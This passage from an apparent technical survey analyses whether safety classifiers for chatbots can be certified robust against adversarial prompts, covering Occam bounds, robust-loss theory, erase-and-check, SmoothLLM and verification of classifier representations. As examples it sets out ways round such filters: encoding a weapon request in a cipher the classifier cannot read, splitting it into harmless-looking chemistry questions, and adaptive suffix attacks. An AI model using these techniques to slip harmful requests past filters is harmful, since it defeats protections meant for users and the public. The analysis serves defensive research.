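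In the other example, no short repair exists. The input is a string $z$ of $n$ random bits, preceded by one extra number. The label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function so irregular that no algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing in less than exponential time. The extra number is $\varepsilon\, g(z)$, so a classifier that reads only this number is always right. But the attacker can shift the number by $\varepsilon$ and make it the same for both labels. The classifier then has to compute $g$ from $z$. If $g$ is a random function of 30 bits, writing it down takes about a billion bits.

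Nakkiran calls the extra number an "easy but fragile" feature. An explicit word that appears in nearly all of a company's harmful prompts could be another such feature, since an attacker can leave it out. Nakkiran concedes that a function as irregular as $g$ is unlikely to occur in nature. The example shows that robustness can require a far more complex classifier, but not that it does for any real task.

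Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, prove a related result for neural networks. They assume that inputs with different labels are well separated, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists. A network of moderate size, roughly the number of training examples times the number of input dimensions $d$, can then fit all the training data robustly. But for some data, only a network whose size is exponential in $d$ can achieve low robust error on new inputs. This is true even for some data that a linear classifier with about $d$ parameters classifies perfectly when the inputs aren't perturbed. If the data vary in only $k$ dimensions, the required size is exponential in $k$ instead.

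These are worst cases, and results from experiments on image classifiers are more mixed. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex classifiers were generally more robust to four gradient-based attacks. Simpler ones could do better against Pixle, an attack that uses only the classifier's scores.

Training a network on attacks doesn't necessarily make it use more complex features. In an experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained this way relied only on the simplest features as long as the permitted changes to inputs were small. When the changes were large enough that robustness required the complex features too, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

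### Short rules with a wide margin

*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows when a short rule can be robust. It starts from Li and colleagues' assumption that inputs with different labels are far apart. This assumption alone isn't enough, because if the label depends on whether an odd number of $d$ yes/no features are "yes", any decision tree that does clearly better than guessing has size exponential in $d$.

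They therefore assume a margin. If a linear classifier's weights are scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, the data have margin $\gamma$ when the weighted sum is at least $\gamma$ for every positive example and at most $-\gamma$ for every negative one. Changing every feature by less than $\gamma$ moves the sum by less than $\gamma$, so it can't change how any of these examples is classified.

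This explains the apparent conflict with the negative results. The margin is thin in Nakkiran's first example, where the weighted sum averages 0.02 and the attacker can move it by 0.5. In Li and colleagues' proof, the separable data that small networks cannot classify robustly must also have a thin margin, because otherwise the linear classifier itself would be robust.

Given a margin of $\gamma$, Moshkovitz and colleagues can build a short scoring rule from conditions of the form "feature $i$ is at least $\theta$". The rule gives a positive verdict if at least half the conditions hold. They prove that however the examples are weighted, some single condition beats random guessing by nearly $\gamma/2$. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the condition that works best on the examples the current score handles badly. The number of conditions it needs to reach an error rate of $e$ is proportional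 to $\ln(1/e)/\gamma^2$ and does not depend on the number of features.

Their algorithm achieves robustness by lowering every feature of each positive training example by $\tau$ and raising every feature of each negative one by $\tau$. Raising a feature can never change a positive classification to negative, because every condition in the rule requires a high value. So if the rule accepts the lowered version of a positive example, it also accepts everything within $\tau$ of the original. The same argument shows that if the rule rejects the raised version of a negative example, it also rejects everything within $\tau$ of the original.

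The method produced the smallest classifier on nine of 13 public datasets and had the best robustness, or tied for it, on eleven. Its accuracy was within 3% of the best on nine. The dataset closest to content moderation consists of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method on the spam data | Average size (conditions or tree nodes) | Accuracy | Average change needed to flip a verdict |
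|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decision tree | 153.9 | 92% | 0.00 |
| Decision tree trained for robustness | 72.3 | 87% | 0.04 |
| Earlier scoring method | 29.5 | 88% | 0.02 |
| Scoring rule of Moshkovitz and colleagues | 5.6 | 79% | 0.05 |

The smallest classifier was the most robust here, but also the least accurate by 8 points. The guarantee is weaker than the measured robustness. Even after Moshkovitz and colleagues removed the 6% of emails that prevented linear separation, the margin was only 0.000002, so their theorem guarantees robustness only to changes of about one millionth.

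On six of the other datasets, every feature is a yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0. The tree methods place their thresholds halfway, so flipping a verdict takes a change of 0.5, and the methods almost automatically score 0.5 for robustness. A real attacker would change an answer from "yes" to "no", a change of 1, and the robustness score doesn't measure how hard that is.

### The gap between a rule and its reader

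For a policy in plain language, the backbone supplies the yes/no answers, so an attacker can make the backbone answer wrongly without changing the policy. Suppose the company's whole policy is "Block requests for weapon synthesis. Block requests for working malware. Allow everything else." At 2.8 nats per word, the figure for the 30-word hate-speech prompt, these 13 words take about 36 nats. If the policy made no errors on 10,000 prompts, its certificate would bound the error rate at 0.4%.

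To apply the policy, the backbone has to answer two questions, whether the prompt asks for weapon synthesis and whether it asks for malware. Let $b(x)$ be its pair of answers and $b^*(x)$ the pair that a careful reviewer would give. The filter's verdict is $r(b(x))$, where $r$ blocks the prompt if either answer is yes. If the correct label is $r^*(b^*(x))$, then for every distribution $Q$,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \Pr_Q[\,b(x) \neq b^*(x)\,] + \Pr_Q[\,r(b^*(x)) \neq r^*(b^*(x))\,].$$

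The last term is the error due to the rule, and here the rule is easy to identify exactly. Two questions have four possible pairs of answers, so there are 16 possible rules. Four correctly labelled prompts, one for each pair, exclude all but the correct one. The error due to the rule is then zero under every distribution, including the attacker's.

The backbone's error can still be 100%. Consider an attacker who wants help with a weapon:

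1. The attacker asks directly. The backbone answers "yes" and "no", and the filter blocks the prompt.
2. The attacker writes the same request in a cipher that the chatbot can decode but the classifier's backbone can't. A reviewer who decoded it would still answer "yes" to the first question. The backbone answers "no" to both, so the third rule applies and the prompt gets through.
3. The company adds "Block encoded text." This takes about 8 more nats and raises the certificate only to 0.5%. But the backbone now has to recognise encoded text, and the attacker can look for an encoding that it misses. The new rule may also block programmers who paste encoded data for harmless reasons.
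4. The attacker splits the request into several ordinary-looking chemistry questions. Reviewers may now disagree about whether any one of them is a request for weapon synthesis, so even $b^*(x)$ is unclear.

In the second step, the filter applied the right rule to a wrong answer. A shorter rule wouldn't have helped, because "weapon synthesis" is short only if the backbone already represents the concept. The certificate doesn't count that representation towards the rule's length, which is valid for inputs drawn from $P$. But an attacker can search for mistakes anywhere in the backbone's billions of parameters.

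The company could spell out what counts as weapon synthesis, but the policy would be longer and the backbone would have to interpret the definition. It could also replace the backbone with exact checks, such as a list of forbidden words. Such a filter is predictable, but an attacker can get past it by avoiding the words. Exact checks make $b(x)$ reliable for questions about wording, but the policy is about what the user is asking for.

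### Two systems with compact rules

*MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a list of plain-language rules from labelled examples. One language model applies the current rules to a batch of documents. Other models examine its errors and propose adding, editing or removing a rule, and the system keeps the change if the score on that batch improves. The system learned nine rules on average.

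Nine rules can still make a long description. One published example, a rule about which dates in legal documents count as private, is 50 words long. Nine rules of that length would total 450 words, more than the 400-word moderation policy whose certificate was higher than the error rate with no filter.

Thareja and colleagues warn that models can interpret rules inconsistently even when the rules seem clear to humans. In their tests on healthcare documents, a 14-billion-parameter model using only the learned rules had an F1 score of 16.3 out of 100. With the same rules and five similar training examples added to its input, it scored 49.6. The examples provide information of their own, but the rules alone clearly didn't determine the model's verdicts.

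Thareja and colleagues tested MAC mainly on marking personal information in legal, financial and healthcare documents. They used 192 documents from each field, with 160 for training, 16 for choosing among versions of the rules and 16 for testing. They also tested whether learned rules helped a model call software functions correctly. They fixed the test inputs in advance, and nobody rewrote a document to get past the rules, so MAC's scores provide no evidence about jailbreaks.

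*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, is a defence against jailbreaks that doesn't classify anything. It uses a small tree of rules to rewrite each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The rules insert punctuation marks at set positions, such as before or after a particular word. The idea is that many jailbreaks depend on precise wording or formatting, while an ordinary question is still understandable with some stray punctuation. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, chose the positions and characters using 230 training prompts.

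In the test, 33 open-weight chatbots received 1,120 harmful requests, both unaltered and combined with 22 types of jailbreak. A language model scored each answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. At 26.9%, three independent tries would still give an attacker a 61% chance of getting at least one answer scoring 8 or more.

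Reš and colleagues chose the attacks in advance and didn't adapt them to the defence. They used different harmful requests for training and testing, but the same 22 types of jailbreak, so the test measures performance on new requests with familiar types of jailbreak. They also didn't compare the learned rules with punctuation inserted at random, so it is unclear whether the learning made a difference.

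They claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rules. Such an attacker could apply the same rewriting to each candidate prompt and keep searching until one works with the punctuation inserted. This might succeed, since in the test the "randomsearch" attack, which finds its wording by optimisation, still had a median score of 8 with the defence in place, even though nobody had optimised it against the punctuation.

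## Can the bound be restored if the attacker's rewrites are known?

The Occam bound still holds when attackers may rewrite prompts, provided the company can specify the permitted rewrites and find the worst one for every labelled prompt. Write $U(x)$ for the set of permitted rewrites of $x$, including $x$ itself. The robust loss of a filter $h$ on the prompt $x$ is

$$\ell_U(h,x) = \max_{z \in U(x)} \mathbf{1}[\,h(z) \neq y(x)\,],$$

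which is 1 if any permitted rewrite fools the filter and 0 otherwise. Its average under $P$ is the robust error, $\mathrm{rob}_P(h)$, and its average over the sample is the robust training error, $\mathrm{rob}_S(h)$.

### The same proof with a different loss

In the proof of the Occam bound, $Z_i$ recorded whether the filter mislabelled the $i$-th sampled prompt. Let it record instead whether the filter mislabels any rewrite of that prompt. For a fixed filter and a fixed $U$, $Z_i$ is still a 0 or 1 that depends only on the $i$-th prompt. The $Z_i$ are therefore still independent, each with mean $\mathrm{rob}_P(h)$, and the rest of the proof goes through word for word. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

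$$\mathrm{rob}_P(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{rob}_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof now holds despite the attacker because each prompt is drawn at random before the attacker rewrites it, and the loss is already calculated on the worst rewrite. The number of rewrites doesn't appear in the bound.

The 200-bit rule set has a training error of 2% on 10,000 prompts. If rewrites fool it on another 4% of them, its robust training error is 6%. The sharper kl version of the bound then limits its robust error to 10.8%, compared with 5.3% for its ordinary error.

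Unlike a guarantee on the ordinary miss rate, this certificate still holds when an attacker tries repeatedly. If the robust miss rate is 1%, then for 99% of harmful requests no number of tries within $U$ will succeed. But this rate is still an average over requests drawn from $P$, and attackers may all want something in the other 1%.

### Which rewrites, and who finds the worst one?

The certificate covers only rewrites in $U$. If $U$ consists of translations and layout changes, the filter may miss every request written in cipher and the certificate will still be true.

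Rewrites in $U$ must preserve the correct label, so making $U$ as large as possible isn't a solution. Suppose $U$ allows the attacker to replace any one word. Then "How do I make a cake?" is a permitted rewrite of "How do I make a bomb?". Under the robust loss, a filter is wrong on the bomb question unless it also blocks the cake question, but blocking the cake question is itself an error, so no filter can get both right.

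The company also has to find the worst rewrite of each training prompt. This is easy if $U(x)$ is a short list. With 50 languages and eight layouts, each prompt has 400 versions, and the company can run its filter on all four million texts. But if a prompt has 20 words that can each take four forms, it has about a trillion versions, which is too many to check one by one.

A company can't check a trillion versions of 10,000 prompts, so it would have to search for ones that fool the filter. Red-teaming, in which people or programs look for inputs that get past a safeguard, is one such search. If red-teamers fool the filter on 6% of the training prompts, the robust training error is at least 6%, but it could be 60%. The bound needs an upper limit on this error, so although putting 6% into the formula would again give 10.8%, that figure wouldn't be a certificate.

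If the company fixes an automated attack program and its computing budget in advance, it can certify a limit on how often that program will fool a given filter on new prompts from $P$. The Occam bound applies because whether the program fools the filter on a given prompt is again a 0 or 1. The bound doesn't limit how often a better program will succeed.

### Counting patterns in infinite classes

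For an infinite class, the VC dimension $d$ normally replaces the description length. With robust loss, the bound depends instead on the VC dimension of the loss itself, which is the largest number of prompts on which the filters can produce every pattern of robust errors.

If each prompt has at most $r$ rewrites, this number can't be much larger than $d$. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* gives a short counting proof. Take $m$ prompts, which have at most $mr$ rewrites between them. By a standard lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $mr$ texts in at most $(emr/d)^d$ ways. These labels determine which prompts have a robust error, so all $2^m$ patterns can occur only if

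$$2^m \le (emr/d)^d.$$

For $d = 10$, this limits $m$ to 116 with 100 rewrites per prompt and to 189 with 10,000. The required sample size therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of rewrites per prompt.

*Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) had earlier proved a bound that grows with $r \log r$. It also showed how to find a good classifier by treating the problem as a game between learner and attacker. The algorithm gives a weight to every rewrite of every training prompt. In each round it picks the filter with the lowest weighted error, then raises the weights of the rewrites that this filter gets wrong. The final classifier draws one of the chosen filters at random for each input.

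Their theorem guarantees that the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on the training set after $4n \ln(r)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For 10,000 prompts with 100 rewrites each and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 74 million rounds, each of which requires finding the best filter for a million weighted texts. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice. The random choice of filter has another drawback for a safety classifier, because an attacker who fails can resubmit the same text and may get a different filter.

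### A class in which every filter fails

The counting proof fails when there are infinitely many rewrites. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs classes of VC dimension 1 from which no amount of data is enough to pick a robust filter, even though each class contains a perfect one.

For a sample of 10,000, the construction uses 30,000 harmful prompts, each with its own infinite set of rewrites. The class contains one filter for every possible choice of 10,000 of these prompts. Each filter misses exactly one rewrite of each of its chosen prompts and catches everything else. No two filters miss the same text.

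The VC dimension of this class is 1. To label two texts in all four ways, one filter would have to miss both texts and another would have to miss only the first, but in this construction no two filters miss the same text.

Now let $P$ give equal probability to 20,000 of the prompts and none to the other 10,000. One filter has all its blind spots on the prompts left out, so its robust error is zero. The company sees at most 10,000 different prompts and can discard every filter with a blind spot on one of them. Each remaining filter has its 10,000 blind spots among at least 20,000 unseen prompts, and the company cannot tell from the sample which of these never occur. Whichever filter it picks will on average have at least 5,000 blind spots among the 20,000 prompts that do occur, a robust error of at least 25%.

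Many developers use adversarial training, which minimises a classifier's errors on rewritten training examples. This method fails here because thousands of the prompts in use did not appear in training, and many classifiers make no errors on the rewritten training examples.

The company can still succeed by using a classifier from outside the class. No single filter in the class blocks every text, but a majority vote of any three does, because at most one of the three misses any given text. Blocking everything is correct in this example because all the texts are harmful.

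### Why a vote works in general

Montasser and colleagues prove that for every class of finite VC dimension, and any $U$ whatever, some learner achieves low robust error, though its classifier may lie outside the class. Their learner builds a vote as follows, assuming that some filter in the class has no robust errors:

1. It takes a small group of training prompts, with a size proportional to $d$, and finds a filter in the class that is right on every rewrite of those prompts.
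2. It repeats this for other groups. However one weights the rewrites of all the training prompts, at least one of the resulting filters has a weighted error below one third.
3. A procedure called boosting combines such filters. It keeps moving weight to the rewrites that the filters so far get wrong, until at least five ninths of the filters are right on every rewrite of every training prompt.
4. The majority vote then makes no robust errors on the sample. A small number of training prompts determine all the filters in the vote, so a sample compression bound applies to its robust error.

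The set of rewrites can be infinite. Finitely many filters can label a text in only finitely many ways, so the learner needs just one rewrite for each pattern of labels.

The proof may require a very large sample, because the sample size grows with the product of $d$ and the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension can be exponential in $d$, although it is proportional to $d$ for linear classifiers.

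### What this means for one compact rule

This impossibility result doesn't apply to a single short rule set. Specifying a filter in the construction above requires identifying which 10,000 of the 30,000 prompts have blind spots. That takes about 27,500 bits, too many for a useful Occam bound from 10,000 examples. A short description therefore prevents this failure, even though a low VC dimension doesn't. If a 200-bit rule set makes no robust errors on the sample, its robust error is at most 1.4% with 95% confidence, even if every prompt has infinitely many rewrites.

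A short, robust rule set may not exist, since Nakkiran showed that a task with an accurate short rule may have only long robust ones. A majority vote could be tried next, but using nine 200-bit rule sets lengthens the description to 1,800 bits, and the certificate with no robust training errors is then 12.5%. The vote would also be harder to read than a single rule set, which matters to a company that chose short rules so that people could check them.

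### Rewrites that can change the label

These results assume that every rewrite keeps the original prompt's label, so that one labelled prompt gives the label of every text in $U(x)$. If the attacker's rewrites can change the correct label, even very simple rules become hard to learn.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied attackers who change some of an input's yes/no features. They count a classifier as correct if it gives the changed input the label the true rule gives it, which may differ from the original input's label. In this setting, no non-trivial class of rules can be learned robustly under every distribution from a sample of reasonable size, even if the attacker can change only one feature. This is because $P$ may never produce the inputs on which two candidate rules differ, so the sample may not be enough to tell which rule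 is right, but the attacker can reach those inputs with a single change.

A more favourable distribution doesn't help much. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) considers inputs whose features are all independent coin flips. The rules are monotone conjunctions, which require every feature on some list to be present. If two such rules have separate lists of 20 features, each rule holds for about one input in a million, and a sample of 360,000 has roughly an even chance of containing no input that satisfies either. In that case, the learner can't tell which rule is correct. But a typical input already has about ten of the 20 features on each list, so an attacker who can change ten features can make one of the rules true on more than half of all inputs. A learner who guessed the wrong rule will mislabel them.

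In general, the sample must grow almost as fast as $4^\rho$, where $\rho$ is the number of features the attacker can change. The same is true for decision lists, the compact rule sets of the earlier examples, because every monotone conjunction is a decision list. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that a sample proportional to the number of features is enough when there is no attacker.

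Rewriting a request can change its correct safety label. A request for weapon instructions remains harmful in translation, but it may stop being harmful if the attacker makes it vague enough. A company that includes such rewrites in $U$ has to label them separately.

### Erasing what the attacker added

For some kinds of rewrite, one can prove an upper limit on the robust loss without trying every rewrite. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, one of the first such methods for language models. It defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt, such as a string of apparent nonsense at the end that makes a chatbot comply.

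Suppose the attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 texts. One of them is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check blocks it with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. The robust miss rate is therefore no higher than the filter's miss rate on harmful prompts without a suffix.

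This lets the company certify the filter without searching for bad suffixes. Suppose it fixes the filter in advance, draws 1,000 harmful prompts and finds that the filter misses 80 of them. With 95% confidence, the filter's miss rate on such prompts is at most 10.3%, and the same limit covers all the suffixes.

The running time depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a submitted prompt of 100 tokens, the number of texts to check is:

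| Where the attacker may add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 scattered anywhere | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* gives running time as the method's main limitation. It also reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the number of erased tokens rises, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter had a false-alarm rate of 1.3% and its errors on the 21 texts were independent, erase-and-check would block 24% of safe prompts. The texts overlap, so the real figure should be lower.

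Some of these false alarms are unavoidable. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" is an acceptable question, but it becomes harmful without its last word. If the filter catches the harmful question, erase-and-check must also block the one about shelters. The guarantee treats anything added to a harmful prompt as an attempt to disguise it, although the added words may change what the user is asking for.

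### Drowning out the attack with noise

Adding random noise to each input before classifying it also limits what an attacker can do. Two similar rewrites then give almost the same distribution of noisy versions, so the attacker's exact choice matters less. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) analyses cases in which noise reduces an infinite set of rewrites to a limited number of distributions. It proves that a classifier from inside the class is then enough, without a vote of several filters. The sample needed grows with the VC dimension and the logarithm of the number of distributions.

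SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas introduced in 2023, uses noise to defend chatbots against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and runs the chatbot on every copy. A classifier judges whether each answer shows a successful jailbreak, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict. Like the punctuation that *AlcaTRAz* inserts, these changes are meant to break attacks that depend on exact wording, such as nonsense suffixes.

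The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of its suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter chatbots, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but did not reach zero. For one type of suffix attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

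$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376 k} + 0.013.$$

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters of its suffix have changed. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the curve gives $k = 6$.

Their worked example has a prompt of 240 characters, of which the last 100 are the attacker's suffix. SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, or 24, in each copy. On average ten of these fall in the suffix, and at least six do so with probability 97.8%. Each copy therefore defeats the attack with probability at least

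$$\alpha = 0.95 \times 0.978 = 0.929.$$

With ten copies, the defence fails only if the attack succeeds on at least six. The probability of this is at most

$$\sum_{j=6}^{10} \binom{10}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{10-j} \approx 0.00002,$$

or about one in 48,000. Under the original assumption that $\varepsilon$ is zero, it would be about one in 44 million. Kumarappan and Mehrotra set a target of 95% and recommend ten copies, but by their formula three copies would give 98.6%.

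The calculation is correct if every suffix meets the assumption. But the curve averages success rates over many suffixes, which can hide large differences between them. Suppose that 5% of suffixes still work however many characters are changed, and the other 95% always break. The average success rate is then 5%, as in the example, but the defence fails against that 5% of suffixes because the attack succeeds on all ten copies. The constant 0.013 in the fitted curve is consistent with a small share of such suffixes.

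The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the changed copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models, and that attacks which rephrase the request need a larger $k$. In effect, they estimate $\varepsilon$ by red-teaming, so their certificate covers a distribution $Q$ of known attacks like the ones they tested, but not the worst rewrite in a set $U$.

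### Verifying a region inside the classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid specifying rewrites of text at all. They look at the last step of a safety classifier, where the backbone has turned the input into a list of numbers $v$, its representation. The classifier then computes a score between 0 and 1,

$$f(v) = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

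and flags the input if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The researchers draw a region around the representations of known harmful prompts and check whether the classifier would flag every point in it.

If the region is a box, with $v_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$ for each $i$, the score is lowest at the corner where $v_i = l_i$ if $w_i$ is positive and $v_i = u_i$ if it is negative, because the score rises with $w \cdot v + b$. If the classifier flags this corner, it flags the whole box. This check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates, even for a large model.

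Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on the older language models BERT and GPT-2 and on Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic prompts, using either one box per classifier or several smaller ones. No configuration passed, because the boxes always contained a point that the classifier would label harmless.

This result is less informative than it sounds. When the researchers ran the classifiers directly on the 10,000 prompts, some prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. Any box that contains a prompt the classifier misses must fail. An ordinary test on the same prompts would have revealed those misses and also produced the texts.

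Their other method replaces the box with a probability distribution made of one or more bell curves (Gaussians) fitted to the representations. They then calculate how much of the total probability lies above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage. They used an "optimal" threshold that balances misses against false alarms, and a "pessimistic" one low enough to catch every toxic prompt in a test set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. The last column below follows from the precision they report on that set.

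| Classifier | Toxic test prompts caught, optimal threshold | Certified coverage, optimal threshold | Certified coverage, pessimistic threshold | Harmless test prompts blocked, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

BERT had full coverage at the pessimistic threshold, but at that threshold it also blocked more than half of the harmless prompts. GPT-2 had the highest coverage at the optimal threshold, although it was the least accurate of the three models on the test set.

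Coverage also depends on how well the bell curves fit. Llama's two thresholds are the same, and it caught all 100 toxic test prompts, which would be practically impossible if it really caught only 80% of prompts from that source. The fitted distribution is probably wrong. Kezins and colleagues concede that the simplified bell curves they had to use for a model of Llama's size ignore correlations and may misjudge the spread of harmful representations. The percentages are exact for the fitted distribution but have no confidence statement about real prompts.

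Even with a perfect score, the verified region would leave out many harmful texts. When the researchers drew a single box around the Llama classifier's representations of 9,900 toxic prompts, it contained only 23% of the other toxic prompts from the same dataset. All the examples were of toxicity, so requests for help with weapons or self-harm may lie outside the region. The region also contains points that may not correspond to any text, and the researchers have no way to turn a failing point back into a prompt.

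The backbone is again the weak point, because a cipher or an unusual phrasing may put a harmful request outside the region, where the verification doesn't apply. Ruling this out would require proving that the backbone maps every permitted rewrite of a harmful prompt into the region. Existing methods compute limits on how far the representation can move through each layer of the network, but Kezins and colleagues report that the errors accumulate with depth until the limits are too loose to be informative. They leave the backbone unverified and call a complete analysis an open problem.

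## What can be guaranteed for arbitrary inputs if the classifier may abstain?

A classifier that may decline to answer, which learning theorists call abstention or rejection, can avoid errors even on inputs that an attacker has chosen freely. A safety filter that abstains on a prompt would block it or send it to a human reviewer. But the filter will also reject some harmless prompts, and in bad cases all of them.

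### Answer only where every consistent rule agrees

The simplest scheme keeps every hypothesis in $H$ that labels the whole sample correctly. If all these hypotheses give a new input the same label, the filter returns that label, and otherwise it abstains. In a realisable problem the true rule is among the hypotheses kept, so any label they all agree on must be correct. The argument doesn't involve a distribution, so the guarantee holds however the input was chosen.

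Suppose a filter reads one number between 0 and 1 from each prompt, and a prompt is harmful exactly when its number lies in some unknown interval. The harmful prompts in the sample range from 0.42 to 0.58, and the nearest acceptable ones are at 0.40 and 0.61. Every interval that fits the sample includes 0.42 to 0.58 and excludes 0.40 and 0.61. These intervals disagree only between 0.40 and 0.42 and between 0.58 and 0.61, so the filter abstains only in those two gaps. With 10,000 labelled prompts spread evenly along the line, the gaps would shrink and together hold about 0.04% of ordinary traffic.

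El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study how much coverage (the share of inputs it answers) a classifier must give up for higher accuracy in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* that no classifier that is always right can answer more inputs than one that answers only when all hypotheses that fit the sample agree. If two such hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be the true rule, so any answer might be wrong.

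They also consider an attacker who rewrites a prompt. If the filter only has to label the text it receives, a rewritten prompt is just another input and the same guarantee applies. If it has to recover the label of the original prompt, it can answer only when all the texts the attacker could have started from lie in the region of agreement and have the same label. For linear classifiers, the filter can compute the distance from an input to the nearest point of disagreement. Its verdict is then guaranteed to be right if the attacker moved the input less than that distance. Many robustness certificates guarantee only that a small change won't alter the verdict, so even a filter that blocks everything can satisfy them.

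### Coverage can fall to zero

Suppose the sample in the interval example contains no harmful prompts. The true interval could lie between any two neighbouring acceptable prompts, so the filter has to abstain on every number it hasn't seen. It therefore abstains on almost all ordinary traffic, although a filter that passed everything would rarely be wrong. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that the scheme can abstain on every input even when $P$ and $Q$ are the same.

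Rivest and Sloan proposed in 1988 that a learner should make no errors and abstain rarely. Kivinen showed two years later that meeting this standard takes an exponential number of examples even for rectangles with evenly spread data, as Goldwasser and colleagues recount.

The compact rule sets of the earlier examples do badly too. Each rule in those decision lists requires particular answers to two of 256 yes/no questions, so a prompt has 32,640 pairs of answers. If one of these pairs never occurs in the sample, we can add a rule at the top of the list that gives prompts with that pair the opposite verdict. The longer list still fits every labelled prompt, so the filter has to abstain unless the class excludes the list for its length. Suppose a typical prompt has ten pairs that each occur in one of every 10,000 prompts, independently of one another. A sample of 10,000 prompts has about a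 1% chance of containing all ten, so the filter would abstain on at least 99% of such prompts.

Coverage under a different distribution $Q$ depends on where $Q$ puts its weight. Balcan and colleagues measure this with the quantity

$$\Theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r \ge \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr_{x \sim Q}[\,\text{some rule within } r \text{ of the true rule disagrees with it on } x\,]}{r},$$

where "within $r$" means that the two rules disagree on at most a share $r$ of draws from $P$. With a sample of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, the filter answers at least $1 - \Theta(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon - \delta$ of the inputs from $Q$ on average.

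If $P$ is spread evenly and the true interval covers at least a quarter of the line, then $\Theta$ is at most 4 for ordinary traffic, and coverage is nearly complete. But if attackers send only prompts within 0.001 of an endpoint, $\Theta(0.001)$ is 1,000 and the formula doesn't guarantee any coverage.

Coverage can also remain high when $P$ and $Q$ have no inputs in common, a shift that makes bounds based on total variation distance useless. If every linear classifier that fits the sample puts all of $Q$ on the same side, the filter can answer every input from $Q$ correctly.

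### Why the filter has to see the incoming prompts

Goldwasser and colleagues allow some errors, which lets them limit how often the filter rejects ordinary inputs. Their motivating example is detecting explicit images. Spammers who advertise with such images distort them until a detector passes them. Yuan and others (2019) found that these spammers use conspicuous tricks, such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture. A list of small permitted changes would not cover such tricks.

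No guarantee is possible for arbitrary inputs unless the classifier can abstain. If every labelled example were the same image, the classifier would learn nothing about other images, and an attacker could send only those.

The filter also needs to see the incoming inputs, without labels, before it decides which to reject. In the interval example, the filter had 10,000 acceptable prompts and no harmful ones. A company could be in this position if, for instance, harmful examples are illegal to possess. The labelled prompts divide the line into 10,001 gaps, and the harmful interval lies inside one of them. If the filter decides in advance to answer "acceptable" in some gap, attackers may send all their prompts there, but if it abstains in every gap, it rejects everyone.

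Suppose the filter now receives a batch of 10,000 prompts before answering any of them. It rejects all prompts in any gap that contains more than 20 of them and answers "acceptable" to the rest. At most 20 of its answers can be wrong, because the harmful interval lies inside a single gap. Ordinary traffic puts one prompt in each gap on average and exceeds 20 in only about one gap in two million, so the filter hardly ever rejects an ordinary prompt by chance. An attacker could crowd a gap to get ordinary prompts rejected, but this takes about 20 prompts per gap, and an average gap holds only 0.01% of ordinary traffic.

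### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

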